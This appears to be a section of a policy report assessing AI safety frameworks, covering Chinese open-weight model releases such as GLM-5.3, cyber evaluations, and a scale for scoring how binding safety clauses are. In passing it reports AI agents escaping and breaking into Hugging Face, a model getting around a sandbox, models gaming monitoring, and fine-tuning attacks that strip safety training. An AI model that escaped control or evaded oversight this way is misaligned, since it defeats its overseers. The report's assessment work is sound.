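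A developer that used version 1.0 should check whether its earlier decisions would still stand under version 2.0 by comparing the lines for each risk area, the definitions of the zones and any new factor in the analysis. A stricter yellow line could mean that a model in routine use now needs controlled deployment. A reworded red line could require new tests even if the old results remain accurate. Until it has made this comparison, the developer should say only that it followed version 1.0.

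### Whether any developer has adopted it

AI Frontiers calls version 1.0 the laboratory's "own risk mitigation strategy", published with its test results. The laboratory also trains models, so it is the developer most likely to use the framework. But publishing a method and applying it to other developers' models do not show that the laboratory has bound itself to stop its own releases at the red lines.

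The entry for the 2025 technical report on a Tsinghua University publications page describes the work as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but names none of them. Zhou is one of the report's authors, so this is a claim by an interested party. It also concerns institutions that study safety and does not mention any company that has made the framework its policy.

Z.AI has a closer connection, because three of its staff contributed to the open-weight companion with five people from Concordia AI, but this does not mean the company has adopted it. There is no public sign that any company has adopted the main Shanghai framework as its own safety framework.

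An assessor told that a company "uses" the framework should ask for a document that names the version, lists the models covered and commits the company to following the framework's rules for each zone. The best evidence would be a release that the company delayed or restricted because a model crossed a yellow line. Without such evidence, the framework can still help an assessor judge a developer's safeguards, but it does not show what Chinese developers normally do.

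## How the method changes for open-weight models, and what Z.AI did with its own

A developer that follows the Shanghai framework can keep a yellow-zone model in use by controlling access. The developer can check who its customers are, filter their requests and the model's answers, and monitor where people deploy the model. None of this works for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run a copy on their own machines. The developer cannot see what happens to the copy or take it back. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI all publish the weights of leading models, so this problem affects much of China's frontier AI.

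Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote the Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (Tse et al.) to adapt the Shanghai framework's six stages to open-weight models. The new framework identifies measures that rely on the developer's control and looks for alternatives that do not. It covers only open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in a dangerous field, so it excludes ordinary open-source projects. It cites version 3.0 of the TC260 framework, so the text cannot be older than 14 September 2026.

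### Four kinds of actor and a lower threshold

A developer has to ask who could use the weights before it can decide how much danger a release creates. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor. Fine-tuning, which appears in the table, means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

| Actor | What they can do with the weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and published tricks for getting past its refusals |
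| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model with public tools and modest computing power |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's own team in expertise, data, money and computing power |

The actors are more dangerous together than the table suggests. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, and an ordinary user can then download a dangerous model without any special skill. A developer that releases its weights publicly also can't give a security firm access while refusing a criminal gang, as the developer of a closed model can.

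This is the main reason Tse and colleagues would treat an open-weight model as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed model. In the power-supply example, the company restricted its network tools to verified security firms. If it had published the weights, the gang could have attached its own tools, so the company would have needed to act on weaker signs of danger.

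Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold should be. They use the red and yellow lines of the Shanghai framework and ask for an overall judgement about the margin of safety, so two developers could agree on every test result and still put the same model in different zones. A developer can make its judgement easier to check by recording the lower threshold before testing begins. It should also take the lines directly from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, because Tse and colleagues list four risk areas in one place and add chemical safety in another.

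### Testing the model an attacker could make

Most safety tests send prompts to a model and examine its answers. The model can behave at least as badly as it does in these tests, but the results reveal little about how an altered copy would behave. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own weights before release, for example by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples or editing its parameters, and then measure its dangerous capabilities again. Outside auditors would need full access to the weights to do the same.

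The research they review supports this. A small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Researchers have also fine-tuned models on as few as ten unrelated examples and restored dangerous knowledge that the models had been made to "unlearn". Even a hospital that fine-tunes a model on harmless records may accidentally weaken the model's guardrails. The gap in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them also grows with size, so Tse and colleagues want developers to consider this gap before deciding how large a model to train.

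They describe tampering tests as giving a tighter upper bound on what attackers could extract. This is somewhat optimistic, because a team with more money or a better method might draw out a capability that the developer's testers could not. The result is an estimate of the worst case, and how useful it is depends on how hard the testers tried.

A developer should also retest the affected parts whenever it materially changes the model's training data, post-training, architecture, tools or release method, because the old results no longer apply to them.

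### Marginal risk

Publishing a capability adds little danger if a criminal can already get it easily elsewhere. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to estimate the *marginal* risk, meaning the risk the release adds to that from existing tools and models.

They then set the level of scrutiny by comparing the open-weight model with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model on a par with them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance. A model well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance.

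The best closed models are a questionable baseline for judging how much an open-weight model could help a criminal. A criminal cannot freely use those models if their developers check identities and block requests. An open-weight model can be much less capable and still be the most useful one the criminal can get, so the comparison with other downloadable models matters more.

Comparing each model with the one before can also hide a gradual rise in risk. Ten releases could each add an acceptable amount but together add too much. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative change, but set no interval for them.

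### The release decision in each zone

The three zones from the Shanghai framework remain, but the question becomes whether and how to release the weights.

| Zone | Decision | Condition or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Full release of the weights | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies that others modify maliciously |
| Yellow | Restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or a hosted service | Developers and hosting platforms must put safeguards in place first |
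| Red | Suspended or postponed release | The developer must evaluate the model again |

A green rating is much harder to justify for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The developer of a closed model can tighten access if monitoring reveals a problem, but an open-weight developer has to get the rating right before release. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, Tse and colleagues can only suggest that the wider ecosystem respond.

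Staged release usually ends with everyone having the weights, but Tse and colleagues do not say what evidence a yellow-zone model should need to reach that last stage. A developer could treat the passage of time as enough. To follow the logic of the zones, the developer should either show that the model now meets the green condition or keep the weights restricted.

The red-zone decision for open-weight models mentions only release, whereas in the main framework the red zone can also stop development. However, Tse and colleagues do refer to development restrictions when they introduce the open-weight zones.

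### Safeguards before and after release

Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it, so Tse and colleagues shift much of the safety work to the training data. They regard filtering out hazardous material as one of the most durable defences, because a user cannot reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added later.

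Even after filtering, a model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies while it is running, the same weakness as in TC260's measure on weapons data. Filtering also probably suits biology better than cyberattacks. A developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens without much harm to a general model, but skill at finding software flaws is hard to separate from skill at programming.

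Developers can release the weights with an extra model that screens prompts and answers. Anyone can switch it off, so it does little against a determined attacker, but it can prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users. Safeguards built into the model itself to resist tampering are promising, but researchers have repeatedly broken them.

After a model's weights are released, the sites that host them, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, become the natural place for identity checks and monitoring. These sites also have limited control, because a user can modify a model and upload it again without the original use restrictions. Tse and colleagues also leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm.

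### Leaving out loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic risks off their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes these risks worse than closed release does. They promise to add them if such evidence appears.

There is a reasonable case for this choice. The text accompanies the Shanghai framework, which already covers loss of control, and is meant to explain what changes when a model's weights are open. Some of the most serious incidents so far have involved closed models, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings, which may help them detect deception.

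Even so, Tse and colleagues give reasons elsewhere to think openness matters. Loss of control includes being unable to stop or correct a system, and they explain that a developer cannot monitor, update or recall published weights. They warn that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safety training, and that a flaw in one base model, such as the ability to game monitoring, could spread to many products.

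Self-replication is another example. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory added a test of whether models can copy themselves when resources are limited. To copy itself outside its developer's systems, a closed model would first have to obtain its own weights, which the developer guards, whereas an open-weight model could download them. The Standard's report that Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute shows that open-weight models can also misbehave in this way, but not that openness caused the behaviour.

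Tse and colleagues treat uncertainty inconsistently. They take uncertainty about modified copies as a reason for more caution about misuse, but they leave out loss of control because evidence is lacking. Since a release cannot be reversed, the cautious approach seems better for both risks.

In any case, a developer cannot use the omission to skip the tests, because Tse and colleagues adopt the Shanghai framework's red lines for loss of control along with its others. A model that crosses one still belongs in the red zone.

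### A threshold that moves with society

Tse and colleagues' other contestable choice is to add societal resilience to deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. A model crosses a threshold when the danger from those three factors exceeds what society can absorb. Whether a capability is acceptable can therefore depend on the time and place.

This makes sense as a description of risk, since help with designing a pathogen is less dangerous if every supplier of synthetic DNA screens its orders. Open weights can also strengthen the defence. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July breach after guardrails stopped American models from helping. But attackers benefit as well. Axios also reports that researchers at Dream found someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated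 cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

The idea has three problems as a rule for releasing weights. Released weights reach every country, including those with the weakest defences, so "society" cannot mean the developer's home market. Resilience can also fall after release, for example if a government cuts its cybersecurity budget, but the weights remain available. Tse and colleagues also give no measure of resilience, so a developer that wants to release its model can assume that defenders will cope.

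A developer could reduce these problems by stating its assumptions about defenders before it sees the test results, and by basing those assumptions on the less prepared places the model will reach. It should count only defences that already exist. For example, finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, completed its assessment on 8 July and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. In CAISI's tests, the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

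The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new types of attack.

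A gap measured in months can understate the difference on the hardest tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a joint American and British test of Kimi K3 in July. Across 41 tasks, the model never achieved the most severe outcome, which was running code of its choice on a target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average.

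The private security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.2, running its own copy of the model through three cyber test suites. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model showed strong technical ability, including in developing custom exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

None of these results shows whether the model would refuse a dangerous request. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested this, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. That article relies on TechCrunch's report of SaferAI's findings, so anyone citing the result would need to get the number of tasks and their wording from SaferAI. A legitimate scientist might also ask for help with some of the biology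 tasks, so a model that refused them all would be safer but less useful.

For an open-weight model, better refusals would mainly hinder ordinary users, because more skilled people can remove them. CAISI makes the same point about its tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards, which measured resistance to prompts designed to defeat them. Someone who hosts the model can bypass the safeguards however well they resist such prompts. Still, if SaferAI's result holds generally, GLM-5.2's safeguards did not hinder even ordinary users.

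### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls. Axios reported that day that only selected security partners would have access, in controlled environments.

Z.AI trained the model to find software flaws by having it practise cyber tasks. The company writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability developed "faster than we expected". Z.AI's own tests gave these results.

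| Test suite | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: developing exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the closed models at finding flaws but remained well behind them at exploiting flaws. It still scored 22 percentage points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so publishing its weights may have given attackers a considerable new capability. A developer that compared GLM-5.3 only with closed frontier models might conclude that its ExploitBench result called for little concern.

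The scores also cast doubt on the earlier release of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model but scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench, and Z.AI attributes every gain to training done on top of that base. Tse and colleagues say a developer should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. Another team might lack Z.AI's training tasks and methods, but by this standard the dangerous capability of GLM-5.2 was probably much higher than its published score suggested.

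The weights appeared on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's article *GLM-5.3*. The identifier in the model's Hugging Face record, also titled *GLM-5.3*, contains a timestamp for the same date, although a developer can create a record before making it public. The delay in releasing the weights therefore lasted about 11 days.

The partners' head start was probably shorter. Tse and colleagues describe a release in three steps, first to vetted partners, then more broadly through Z.AI's service, and finally as downloadable weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* supports the order of the last two steps, since it lists subscriptions and paid access while the weights were still due, but it does not say when sales began. It also reports that Z.AI had released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, so the delay did not cover the whole model family.

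ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect Z.AI's own service, but someone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave them out. Only the safety training stays with the weights, and fine-tuning can undo it. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

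Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but the *GLM-5.3* model card does not include the results. It gives no refusal rate, no test of a tampered copy, no biological tests and no findings from the partners. An outsider can confirm that Z.AI waited for the evaluations to finish, but cannot tell what it learned or whether any result could have stopped the release.

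Z.AI released the weights without using the access controls that a hosting platform can provide. The *GLM-5.3* record shows about 442,000 downloads, none of which required approval. The model card lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones, which are compressed to need less memory. If Z.AI found a serious danger now, it could not correct every copy.

### The Chinese debate on restricting weights

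The government was also considering whether to limit open release. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post on 8 July that researchers expected Beijing to weigh the security risks against an innovation strategy that depends on open weights. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, thought China might decide, as the United States had, that some models were too dangerous to release.

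A few days later, Reuters reported that officials were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced open models, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). Z.AI's founder, Tang Jie, took the opposite view in an internal memo, arguing that security comes from broad participation and oversight. His company benefits from openness, but Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 gives his argument some support.

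At the World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source but also warned about AI's progress, The Wire China reports.

These accounts describe a debate, not a rule in force. Z.AI's unrestricted release of GLM-5.3 in August suggests that no limit on overseas access applied to it then. Such a limit might not make the models safer, because criminals inside China would still have access to them and a single user could pass the weights to someone abroad. An assessor should therefore check which risk a restriction addresses before treating it as a safety measure.

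### What one staged release shows about common practice

A researcher at Concordia AI told reporters that they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of model weights, according to ChinaTechNews. The researcher saw the delay as a sign that risk management was becoming more sophisticated. Concordia AI later wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI, so it is not an independent observer, but the researcher's statement is evidence that such delays were not common practice in August 2026.

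Z.AI was also not applying the finished framework when it released the model, because it published the weights at least 20 days before Tse and colleagues could have completed their text, which uses the release as an example. Z.AI's staff may have worked with the same ideas during drafting, but it would be circular to cite the framework as the reason for the delay and the delay as proof that the framework works.

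The release shows that a Chinese developer in a competitive market can delay releasing its weights and involve outside testers, which makes it harder for other developers to claim that this is impossible. The release does not show that a careful developer must wait 11 days, or that 11 days is enough. For staged release to count as a common practice, other Chinese developers would need to do it, or Z.AI would at least need to do it again. The practice would be much easier to judge if there were a published account of what the testers found and which findings would have led Z.AI to hold back the weights.

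## How to test whether a clause is specific enough to hold a developer to

Nobody outside Z.AI can tell whether it followed a rule when it delayed the GLM-5.3 weights or simply picked a date. Formal texts can be just as hard to check. An assessor cannot hold a developer to a clause that is too loose to break, no matter who issued the clause.

### Six questions and a score out of 12

The procedure below tests a clause's specificity with six questions. The assessor first chooses one practice, such as encrypting model weights, then copies the clause that comes closest to requiring it, in the original language and with its version number. Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points.

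| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Nobody in particular | A type of organisation, such as "developers" | A named organisation or post-holder |
| What triggers the duty? | Nothing stated | An event the developer has to judge, such as a serious risk | An event an outsider could date, such as a release |
| What must they do? | They could comply without carrying out the practice | Carry out the practice by a method they choose | Carry out the practice by a stated method |
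| To what measurable level? | None | A level in words, or a duty to set one | A result that two testers could check and agree on |
| What record proves it? | None | A record whose content or readers the developer chooses | A set record that goes to an outsider by a set time |
| What follows if it fails? | Nothing stated | A consequence if the model fails the test | Also a consequence if the developer breaks the duty |

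The scale was developed for this report, and no regulator or standards body has endorsed it. It measures wording, so a company gets no points for good conduct that its text does not require. A law counts towards the score only if it binds the developer to the clause. Two people should score each clause independently and write down their reasons before comparing results.

A clause that scores 0 on what the developer must do is useless for the practice in question, whatever its total score. For example, a precise clause on encryption could earn 10 points for who, when, level, record and consequence, and still have no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

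### The EU Code of Practice and its legal force

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a useful comparison when applying the scale to the Chinese texts, because it has some legal backing. The AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code. Signatories must then give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria for risk management.

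Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. They have to show their compliance in some other way, much as with a British Approved Code of Practice.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Every signatory must assess four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The signatory must evaluate the model and go ahead only if it decides the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also report on the model to the AI Office before placing the model on the EU market.

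Measure 4.1 of the Code deals with the level of risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes it as requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The Code therefore requires each company to set a measurable limit but does not set one itself.

METR's example framework, drawn mainly from this chapter, is in the public domain, so a developer can copy its language. METR warns that the example may not fully adhere to the Code, and parts of it are placeholders. An assessor should not treat a quotation from it as a quotation from the Code.

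### The wording on biological misuse

The practice to score is pre-release testing of whether a model would help someone make or use a biological weapon. The two Western developers here are OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Text | Wording closest to the practice |
|---|---|
| TC260 framework, version 3.0, principle 1.1 | Take timely measures (及时采取措施) against risks that endanger human survival and development |
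| AIIA commitments, December 2024, Commitment II | "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update" |
| Shanghai framework, zone rule | Controlled deployment in the yellow zone and suspension of "development and/or deployment" in the red zone, with biological threats as one risk area |
| EU Code, Measure 4.1 | Risk tiers that "are measurable", for each systemic risk |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, "High" level | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats |
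| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, CBRN uplift level 1 | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

Three of these entries have caveats. The TC260 wording is a general principle. If a developer relies on a stricter testing clause elsewhere in version 3.0, such as in section 3 or the guidelines for model development (5.1), it should quote that clause in Chinese and have it scored separately. The Shanghai wording follows Chen and colleagues' summary of the zone rule, which is based on version 1.0. If version 2.0 has a more exact biological threshold, the score could rise. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quotes. The company has since published version 3.1, so anyone citing the level should take the wording from there.

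TC260's warning about biological weapons in version 2.0, which China Daily quoted, describes a harm but does not require anyone to act. TC260 paired the warning with a measure to exclude sensitive data from training, but that measure would not require a developer to test the finished model.

### The scores and the reasons for them

| Question | TC260 | AIIA | Shanghai | EU Code | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
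|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What triggers the duty? | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| What must they do? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| To what measurable level? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What record proves it? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| What follows if it fails? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total out of 12** | **1** | **4** | **6** | **10** | **9** | **8** |

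A specific clause names who must act. The sentence in principle 1.1 has no subject, so it could apply to a ministry as easily as to a laboratory. In principle 1.3, TC260 calls for clear safety responsibilities for developers, service providers and users, but does not itself assign them. The China AI Industry Alliance lists 17 companies by their registered names, which fully meets this test. The Shanghai framework is for any developer that chooses to use it. The EU Code binds its signatories, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote a policy for themselves.

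**What triggers the duty.** Commitment II earns 2 points because its trigger is a release or an update, which an outsider can date. The EU Code also earns 2 points, because its report is due before the model reaches the market. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at its High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, so it has to establish the model's level before deployment. The TC260 principle applies only after someone decides that a risk endangers human survival, and the Shanghai zone rule applies only after the developer judges that its model has crossed a line.

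Google DeepMind's duty similarly begins when a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level. This score is debatable because METR counts Google DeepMind among the nine companies whose policies cover the timing or frequency of evaluations, so someone scoring the whole framework might reasonably give it a 2.

A signatory of the AIIA commitments can comply with Commitment II without running any biological test, so the clause scores 0 on what the developer must do. That 0 matters more than the 4 points the clause earns on the other criteria. The TC260 principle has the same gap, because the "measures" it calls for need not include a test. The other four texts all cover biological risk but let the developer choose the tests.

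OpenAI comes closest to scoring 2 points for stating a measurable level. It defines the user as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, the baseline as the tools available in 2021, and the outcome as the creation of a known threat, but it does not define how much help is "meaningful". If novices complete 20% of the steps in a laboratory exercise without the model and 30% with it, OpenAI could call the difference meaningful or not, and an outsider could not prove it wrong.

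Google DeepMind leaves more open, because somebody has to choose the reference scenarios and decide what counts as severe. Other companies differ in the user they consider. According to METR, G42, based in Abu Dhabi, considers a person with only introductory biology experience, whereas Microsoft's medium level concerns help for an expert with PhD-level education. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's even if both companies read their results correctly.

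One test is whether a clause identifies a record that would prove the developer complied. A signatory of the EU Code must send its framework and its model report to the AI Office. METR finds some commitment to accountability in the policies of both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the companies keep more control over what outsiders see. The Shanghai score is based on the laboratory's call to track the main risks over time, which implies some kind of record.

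Li Yangchun, one of the drafters, described a system of checks to CCTV, but a description in an interview earns no points. TC260 could score higher, earning 2 points, by writing those checks into a testing clause with a date and a recipient for the results.

One criterion is what happens if a developer breaks the clause. The Shanghai framework requires a suspension when a model is in the red zone, but it states no consequence for a developer that ignores this rule. The AI Act gives the EU Code legal backing, since the Commission can fine a company that breaches the Act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind get their second point from SB 53, a California law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation, but add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Without SB 53,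 OpenAI would score 8 and Google DeepMind 7.

杭州网 reported Wen Yuheng's remark that Chinese regulators can use the TC260 framework to judge companies. The remark doesn't earn a point, because he was describing how a regulator might use its discretion. A company reading principle 1.1 still could not tell what would happen if it ran no test.

The EU Code, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score too closely to rank, since one disputed answer could close each gap. The gap between those three and the AIIA commitments is more reliable. None of the six texts earns 2 points for its method or its measurable level, so a developer might satisfy the highest-scoring text and still have tested its model badly. The higher totals come mostly from identifying the responsible company, setting a deadline and having some legal backing.

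### What studies of company frameworks have found

In a December 2025 SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored the whole frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. An outsider who disagrees with a result can therefore find the judgement that produced it.

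Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
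| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is highest for governance, where companies can borrow from other industries, and lowest for analysis and evaluation, which includes setting limits. The six texts above show a similar pattern. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks.

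These percentages cannot be compared with the scores out of 12, because OpenAI's 9 is for a single duty, while Stelling and colleagues covered topics from internal audit to risk culture. They acknowledge that their scoring is partly subjective, that they checked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that a company may behave differently from its documents. Their criteria also follow an earlier proposal that Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, wrote with others. An assessor who rejects that proposal as an ideal would have reason to reject the percentages too, but could still use the collected quotations.

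METR used a simpler method, recording which of nine elements appeared in each of twelve companies' published policies, without weights or grades. All twelve policies had safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Without that commitment, a developer could run a weak test and truthfully report that it found nothing.

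Counting a policy's elements can make it look firmer than it is. Nine companies set conditions for halting deployment and nine set capability thresholds. Naver, a South Korean company, is only in the first group. xAI's framework relies heavily on numbers, but METR quotes it as setting out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". On the six questions, xAI could earn 2 points for a measurable level and lose them elsewhere, because a company that says it "may" use a threshold can ignore it without breaking a commitment.

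Eleven of the twelve published company policies that METR compared mention biological or chemical weapons, all except Cohere's. This is reasonable evidence that developers who publish policies address such weapons in them. None of the twelve companies is from mainland China, so the count is not evidence of what Chinese developers do, and they may run tests without publishing a policy.

METR first published its comparison in August 2024 and appears to have last updated it in December 2025. SaferAI does not seem to have updated its study. Both are partly out of date because at least two of the companies have since changed their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, described earlier, is newer and includes three Chinese developers, but safety frameworks are only one of the six areas it grades.

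### When a company loosens its own framework

A company can rewrite its own framework at any time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. METR's comparison quotes version 2.2, so it is not evidence that Anthropic still makes the old pledge.

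The new condition is both weaker and harder to check. An outsider could in principle find out whether a safeguard existed, but would struggle to tell how far ahead Anthropic was of rivals whose best models might still be secret. A condition that depends on rivals also means that no company has to pause if each waits for the others. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards together.

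Revisions can also make a framework stricter. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework: 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, describes the latest version as an overall improvement with a higher security standard, but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgement.

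Version 3.1 was the only version of its Frontier Safety Framework that Google DeepMind released without a press release. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the third version, now carries the note "Updated April 17, 2026" under its original September date. A citation that gives only the post's title and year could refer to the original or the updated text. Stelling and colleagues make the related complaint that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat when a framework has no log of changes and the reasons for them.

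California's law gives companies another reason to loosen their wording, because developers can be fined for violating their own frameworks. A developer that promises to run a named biological test risks a fine if it skips the test, a risk it avoids by promising only to "consider appropriate evaluations". An assessor should therefore keep a dated copy of the framework in force at each release and compare it with the copy from the previous release.

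### Arbitrary numbers and clauses nobody can break

The scale gives points for numbers, which can be arbitrary. The following invented clause would earn all 12 points. Before each release, Company X's head of safety gives an outside laboratory the model without its safeguards. The laboratory asks it 200 set questions about faults in virology protocols. If the model answers more than 60% correctly, the company postpones the release until it has added safeguards and the laboratory has failed to get past them in 500 attempts. The laboratory sends its results to the regulator 14 days before release, and the regulator can fine the company if any step is missing.

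The 60% limit is open to question because nobody knows what score would enable a person to succeed in a real laboratory, where success also depends on equipment, materials and manual skill. The company could train its model to score 59%, or train it on similar questions until the test no longer measured anything useful. A team that has passed an official test may also stop looking for dangers the test does not cover.

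A test score is less exact than it looks. If a model answers 62% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 69%, so the result doesn't establish whether the model is above or below a limit within that range. With 2,000 similar questions, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 64%. A clause that sets a numerical limit therefore needs a rule for close results. For example, it could require the company to treat the model as over the limit unless the whole interval lies below it.

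The argument for numerical limits is that they make it easier to see when a company has broken a clause or weakened it. Under a clause that forbids "meaningful" help with biological weapons, one company could release a model that scores 62% and another could release one that scores 92%, and both could claim to have complied. Nobody could show that either had broken the clause. Stelling and colleagues similarly conclude that the vague commitments in real frameworks make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them. They also argue that an explicit risk tolerance makes any later weakening visible. If Company X raised its limit from 60% to 75%, critics would notice and could demand a reason, whereas a company can change what it means by "meaningful" without changing the text.

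How much support a number needs depends on how it is used. A rough figure is good enough for an early warning, like the Shanghai framework's yellow line, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. A figure used to clear a model for release needs much better support, because a false assurance could help someone kill a great many people. Stelling and colleagues want developers to base such thresholds on a model of how the harm would occur, with a safety margin, and to pair each risk threshold with a required level of protection. A developer that cannot yet supply that reasoning can still commit to a number that triggers further study, provided it does not treat a lower score as proof of safety.

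The objection also limits how an assessor can use the scale. A low score is a good reason not to present a clause as a duty, since nobody could prove a breach. A high score shows only that someone could detect a breach. Company X's clause would earn its 12 points even if 60% were a foolish limit. HSE also treats clear wording as only part of what makes something good practice. Before an assessor could fault a developer for missing the 60% limit, a competent body would need to have examined the figure and the reasons for it.

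## How to judge the independence of a source

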